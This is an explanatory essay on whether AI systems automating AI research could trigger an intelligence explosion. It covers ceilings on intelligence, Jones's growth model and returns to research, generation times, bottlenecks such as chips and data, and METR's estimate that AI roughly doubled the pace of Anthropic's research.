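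How close people are to a ceiling depends on the task. At noughts and crosses, people reached it long ago. At chess, programs now easily beat the best players, so centuries of study still left people well below the ceiling. Long human experience of a task is therefore poor evidence that people are near its limit.

Hutter's theory also has a maximum for intelligence in general, reached by AIXI, an imaginary agent with the highest possible universal intelligence score. No computer can run AIXI, though machines could come closer and closer to it. Hutter does not think a maximum score settles whether an intelligence explosion is possible, though at face value it rules one out. If a chess program's score *I* rises steadily towards 1, which stands for perfect play, the same progress measured as 1/(1 − *I*) heads for infinity, as the mean time between failures does when reliability approaches 100%.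 He finds the first scale more natural for chess. But he also suggests that in a society of machines close to AIXI, even a tiny lead in score might have a large effect by deciding which machines survive, as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

Hutter sees no good argument that people are near the top of the scale of intelligence. He doubts it but says he cannot rule it out. If people were near the top, machines could differ from them mainly in speed and knowledge. People could then record what the machines did, play it back in slow motion and understand it, which would contradict Vinge's idea of an impenetrable future.

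### Ord's list of ceilings

An intelligence explosion could stop long before it reached anything like AIXI. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, starting with the most fundamental:

- *Intelligence itself.* Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game that was unfair from the start, and it could not predict some chaotic systems or the behaviour of other agents.
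- *Intelligence for a given amount of resources.* Our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- *Hardware.* The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- *Method.* The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other kind of program running on the same computer.
- *Training data.* The available data may contain too little about many subjects, especially knowledge that people cannot put into words.
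- *Earlier limits.* Progress may stall because of weaknesses in the AI system that began the process.

Ord notes that people who discuss self-improvement sometimes assume it would stop only at the first of these, and so picture an all-knowing or perfectly rational machine. If it stopped at a lower ceiling, the machine could be much less capable, and two intelligence explosions that began with different systems could end at different levels.

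The first two ceilings appear to be far above human performance at most tasks. The others could be almost anywhere, including below the human level in some subjects. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not help today's methods on tasks where nobody can reliably score the answers. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance on other problems might level off. Engineers could get past such a ceiling with a better method, but nobody can say how long it would take to find one.

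Training data is the most likely source of a ceiling near the human level, because people wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and a model that only imitates its sources might never do better than the best of them. Imitation does not always impose that limit, however. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players with Elo ratings of up to 1,000, and it played at about 1,500. Different players make different mistakes, so a model that picks the most common move avoids many of them. This method would not correct a mistake that everyone makes or produce an idea that nobody has had. To do either, a machine needs another source of information, such as the games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself or experiments in a laboratory.

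Walsh suggests that intelligence may also have limits that emerge from its complexity and that nobody could deduce from physics. He compares them to Dunbar's number, a limit of between 100 and 250 on the stable relationships a person can maintain, which researchers inferred from the sizes of primates' brains and social groups. But a 2021 reanalysis found that the data were too uncertain to support any particular number. Even if such a limit exists, it may come from human memory and the length of the day, neither of which would restrict a machine.

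Machine intelligence certainly has limits, but none of these arguments puts one at the human level. Data or methods could still impose a limit there, and engineers would probably discover it only when their systems stopped improving.

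## Whether self-improvement speeds up or runs down

If the ceiling on machine intelligence is far above the human level, AI systems that build better AI systems might approach it within months or take centuries. We cannot tell which from Good's argument, because he did not consider how much each improvement helps with the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on *cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much more intelligent a machine becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. Researchers now usually study those returns with an equation that economists developed for ordinary technology.

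### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995:

Amount added to A per month = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- **A** is the level of technology. For AI, it usually stands for software efficiency, or how much work a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power.
- **L** is the amount of research labour.
- **λ** (lambda) shows how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. People who duplicate one another's work bring λ below 1, and at 0.5 a doubling of researchers adds only 41%.
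- **β** (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth after each doubling of A.
- **δ** (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows because A rises and L does not. Under full automation, doubling the efficiency of software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is larger than β and falls if β is larger. The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β, so the threshold is r = 1.

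Ord uses r for a different quantity, the power to which A is raised once AI does all the research. That power is 1 + λ − β, and p is a less confusing name for it. Both p and r equal 1 at the threshold, but they differ elsewhere.

Suppose that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The later doublings then depend on r:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Time for ten doublings |
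|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 3.8 months | 3.0 months | 26 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | 14.6 months | 27 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.5, an infinite series of doublings takes only about 29 months in total, so efficiency in the equation becomes infinite at that point. At r = 0.7, progress never stops but keeps slowing. AI could therefore automate all of its own development without setting off an intelligence explosion.

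### A formula that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

Growth formulas like the one for r = 1.5 have misled people before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. The formula gave an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026, but about 8.3 billion people were alive that day.

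The formula's totals fit the real population well for 30 years. It gave about 5.0 billion people for 1990, when the true number was about 5.3 billion, but almost 11 billion for 2010, when the true number was 7 billion. The population's percentage growth rate had peaked in the late 1960s, only a few years after von Foerster published, so anyone watching that rate would have noticed the problem within ten or fifteen years.

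The hyperbola came from a feedback loop between people and ideas. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that, over most of human history, population grew faster when there were more people. More people had more ideas, which helped to feed more people. AI systems that do AI research would form the same kind of loop. The population loop broke because richer people chose to have fewer children, not because the world ran out of ideas or food. AI companies could also break their own loop, for example by using gains in software efficiency to serve customers instead of to run more AI researchers. Li and colleagues show that diverting effort from research in this way can raise the threshold for an explosion.

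### The length of a cycle

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Somebody has to design, train and deploy each system before it can help develop the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*, and proves that a singularity in the mathematical sense is impossible unless the generation time approaches zero.

If every cycle of self-improvement takes at least a week, there are at most 52 or 53 cycles in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total after a year is finite, however large the gains. To reach infinity by a fixed date, AI systems would have to complete infinitely many cycles before it. They could do so if the cycles took 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, because those times add up to one year. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, and their total time grows without limit.

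Whether self-improvement produces a singularity depends more on how quickly the cycles shorten than on the size of the gains. Even tiny gains are enough if the cycles shorten quickly enough and the total gain grows without limit, but no gains are large enough if the cycles shorten too slowly.

Self-improvement can still be fast. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each monthly cycle adds the square of its current level. The continuous version of that rule reaches infinity after one month. The monthly version stays finite at every date, but it gives 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in the first four months and passes three million in the fifth. Li and colleagues reach a similar result for their own models, in which any fixed delay prevents infinite growth but still allows growth far faster than exponential.

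Ord thinks generation times will stop falling at some minimum. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that changes only a small part of what makes the system good at research. Better training methods take months to show results, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. He thinks it plausible that progress would speed up while machines replaced people, settle into very fast exponential growth at machine speed, and then level off at one of the ceilings he lists.

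### Whether ideas get harder to find fast enough

The best-known data on research productivity come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine.

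The philosopher David Thorstad uses this record to argue against an intelligence explosion. Such an explosion would require growth to keep accelerating until machines are vastly more intelligent than people. He expects the acceleration to stop well before then, as new ideas become harder to find and growth runs into bottlenecks and physical limits. He also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in chess, Go and weather forecasting, though whether the chess gains look steady depends on the scale used to measure them.

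The chip data are weaker evidence for his conclusion than they look. Research effort doubled just over four times, an 18-fold rise, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That makes r about 5, far above the threshold, even though ideas were getting much harder to find. For the American economy as a whole, the figures of Bloom and his colleagues imply an r of about a third. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, so that fact does not show which side of the threshold AI research is on. Both values of r count spending on equipment as well as people, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* explains. An r for labour alone would be lower.

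Thorstad has a stronger case about how long the growth would last, since even Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1. If r stayed at 1.5 for only the first five doublings in the example above, software would become 32 times as efficient in about 20 months before progress slowed. That progress would be extraordinary, but nobody knows whether a 32-fold gain is enough to produce a superintelligence.

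In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made the most relevant estimates, for three subfields of AI research. Their central values for r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged the underlying figures and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They also assumed that efficiency now doubles every four and a half months. Under these assumptions, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and after about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

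But the 90% intervals for the three estimates are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values well below 1. The average λ of 1.40 is also suspicious. It would mean that doubling the researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6, but in Jones's model λ cannot be more than 1, because a second team can at best do as much as the first. A more likely explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and the estimate of the researchers' effect includes some of what the extra computers did. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which would make r too high.

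Other errors could bias the result in either direction. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by the names on published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields. They also left out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which have become very important. Economists have tested the equation mostly on growth of a few per cent a year, not on quantities that double every few months.

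### Chips, data and waiting

Even an accurate estimate of r would not settle whether self-improvement speeds up or runs down, because the simple model leaves out everything research needs apart from researchers. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a human one, since AI already works at roughly ten times human speed and can run around the clock. Much of that advantage would disappear if the automated researcher spent many of those extra hours waiting for computing power to test its ideas.

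Whether a huge AI workforce would have to wait for more computing power depends on how large its experiments must be. If ideas that work on a small model nearly always work on a large one, it could test them with little computing power. If researchers can learn only from experiments close to the size of the leading models, they will need more computing power as those models grow. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible in that case. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem, because they reduce the computing power each experiment needs but also let the company train a more advanced model on the same chips, and the experiments have to keep up with that model. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, which is evidence that small experiments can be enough, but nobody has shown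 that this works for every kind of discovery.

Tasks that resist automation could be just as limiting. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people took as long as ever over the remaining 10%, research would go ten times faster, but no faster than that however much the AI improved. Tom Davidson and colleagues modeled both hardware and software and found conditions under which automation spreads quickly enough to overcome this limit. Their result shows what is possible in theory, since there are no good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

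Long training runs limit how quickly one generation of AI can follow another. Developers can shorten the wait by improving a model they have already trained, or by finding ways to reach the same performance with less training. Chan and colleagues do not know how much time either method can save.

Data may be the bottleneck that varies most between fields. After 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. Training models on their own successful attempts at problems can make up for some of the shortage, but mainly where answers are easy to check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that in other areas, AI will probably need new methods to learn from few examples. AI research is mostly code, and an AI system can measure whether a change improved a model, whereas feedback in biology is slower and more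 expensive. The most likely result is therefore an uneven intelligence explosion, in which AI becomes superhuman at improving AI long before it can do much that is new in a laboratory.

### What AI already does in AI research

AI systems have now done most kinds of AI research at least once. Chan and colleagues describe a system that found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts did, and others that sometimes beat experts at predicting which research ideas will work. One automated pipeline generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. But OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

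Isolated successes do not show how much of the ordinary work AI can do. In an index Anthropic publishes to measure this, the share of research and development that Claude carried out with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The company used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders should treat the numbers with caution. Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the share of work AI completed with no human involvement, a separate category in the index, was zero.

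Naam also uses OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long. From benchmark scores, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to reach that 80% rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. He accepts that the two sets of tasks are different, but a gap that large is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate how much research AI can do alone. AI may still contribute a lot, because a person who steps in twice during a day's work may finish it much sooner than they would without AI.

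Figures for productivity are less consistent. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that each researcher's output has therefore at least doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and AI-written code may well be longer. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

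Controlled trials give a reason to distrust such answers. In early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that programmers from the same group took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain may be much larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the trial. The trial is still better evidence than the polls about whether AI speeds programmers up or slows them down, but neither measures what happens inside a leading AI company.

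### Anthropic's doubling

METR had unusually good access when it tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewed employees and saw the scores of unreleased models. Anthropic had already said in a public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which the company thought it plausible that the true factor was higher than 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

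The public version was literally true but gave the wrong impression. METR said it "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold.

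METR's main estimate, from an index that combines many benchmarks, is that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than those of other companies.

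Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives further reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement elsewhere, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also considers the staff polls very weak evidence. It saw no obstacle likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the work.

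If the pace doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then have sped up progress about 1.7-fold, which matches the AI Futures Project's calculation. One would expect this to be far below the 12-fold gain that employees reported, because writing code faster speeds up only the coding part of research, and finishing one's own work sooner does not shorten a training run.

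Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic's reasons for removing the evidence may be good, but without it the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

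### Why the estimates disagree

METR's doubling could equally be a single jump or the start of a runaway feedback loop, though it is often taken as a sign of the second. A company that hired twice as many good researchers would also speed up, and then continue at its new pace. Anthropic has in effect been adding researchers as AI took over more of the work, which would speed up progress for a while even if r were below 1.

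Chan and colleagues judged that AI was close to the threshold for an intelligence explosion but had not reached it. They used a stricter test from Tom Cunningham and several other economists, *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI alone speeds up progress, with no growth in human staff or computing power. METR established that computing power for training had not started to grow faster, but it did not find that progress would keep accelerating if computing power stopped growing.

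Naam looked at similar evidence in September and concluded that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. This can be consistent with Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.2 to 1.9, because Naam describes the loop as it is now and r describes one in which AI does everything. If AI supplies a fifth of the effective research labour, doubling its efficiency adds only 20% to the total, so the feedback is about a fifth as strong as it would be under full automation. In that case, automation alone could close the gap Naam sees, without ideas becoming any easier to find.

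Naam expects AI to become able to improve itself unaided, but he thinks diminishing returns would still prevent a runaway process unless somebody makes a major conceptual breakthrough. So he expects r to be below 1 even when AI does all the work. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt an imminent explosion, according to Noahpinion. They found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. As with computer chips, that alone does not put r below 1. Rising costs would matter more if most of the money went on computing power, because AI can replace human researchers but not chips.

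Evidence since September has also weakened one of Naam's arguments, that progress showed no sign of speeding up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could still defend that view, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic has not released, so it was reasonable for Naam to see none.

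### Measurements that would decide

The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up research would be to have the same researchers work with and without it. METR told The Decoder that such an experiment would be hard to organise but extremely informative. An AI company would have to take its best tools away from some of its staff for weeks at a time, which no company competing with others wants to do.

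That experiment would measure AI's contribution today, but not r. To estimate r, economists need to know how companies divide their spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. A company could also give similar teams very different amounts of computing power and compare how much they discovered. If the teams with little computing power discovered almost as much, a shortage of chips would be unlikely to stop an explosion. The company would also need to check that those teams' discoveries still worked in the largest models, because the evidence about computing power now conflicts on that point.

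Ord suggests that governments require companies to report their generation times, meaning the time between one model and its successor. If that time stayed at several months, growth might still be very fast, but a mathematical singularity would be impossible. OpenAI already reports a different number, the days of work AI agents do for every day of human work, which was 3.1 in mid-August. Li and colleagues point out that this ratio does not measure r or even the amount of useful research, because an agent can run all day without finding anything.

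Even with perfect records, it would take time to distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer must see to do so, if the observer knows the original rate and the exact acceleration to look for. Their formula gives about 29 improvements, using Chan and colleagues' estimates, improvements of 10% each and a 5% risk of error. By then, software would be about 16 times as efficient as at the start, and roughly two-thirds of the time between the start and the model's singularity would have passed.
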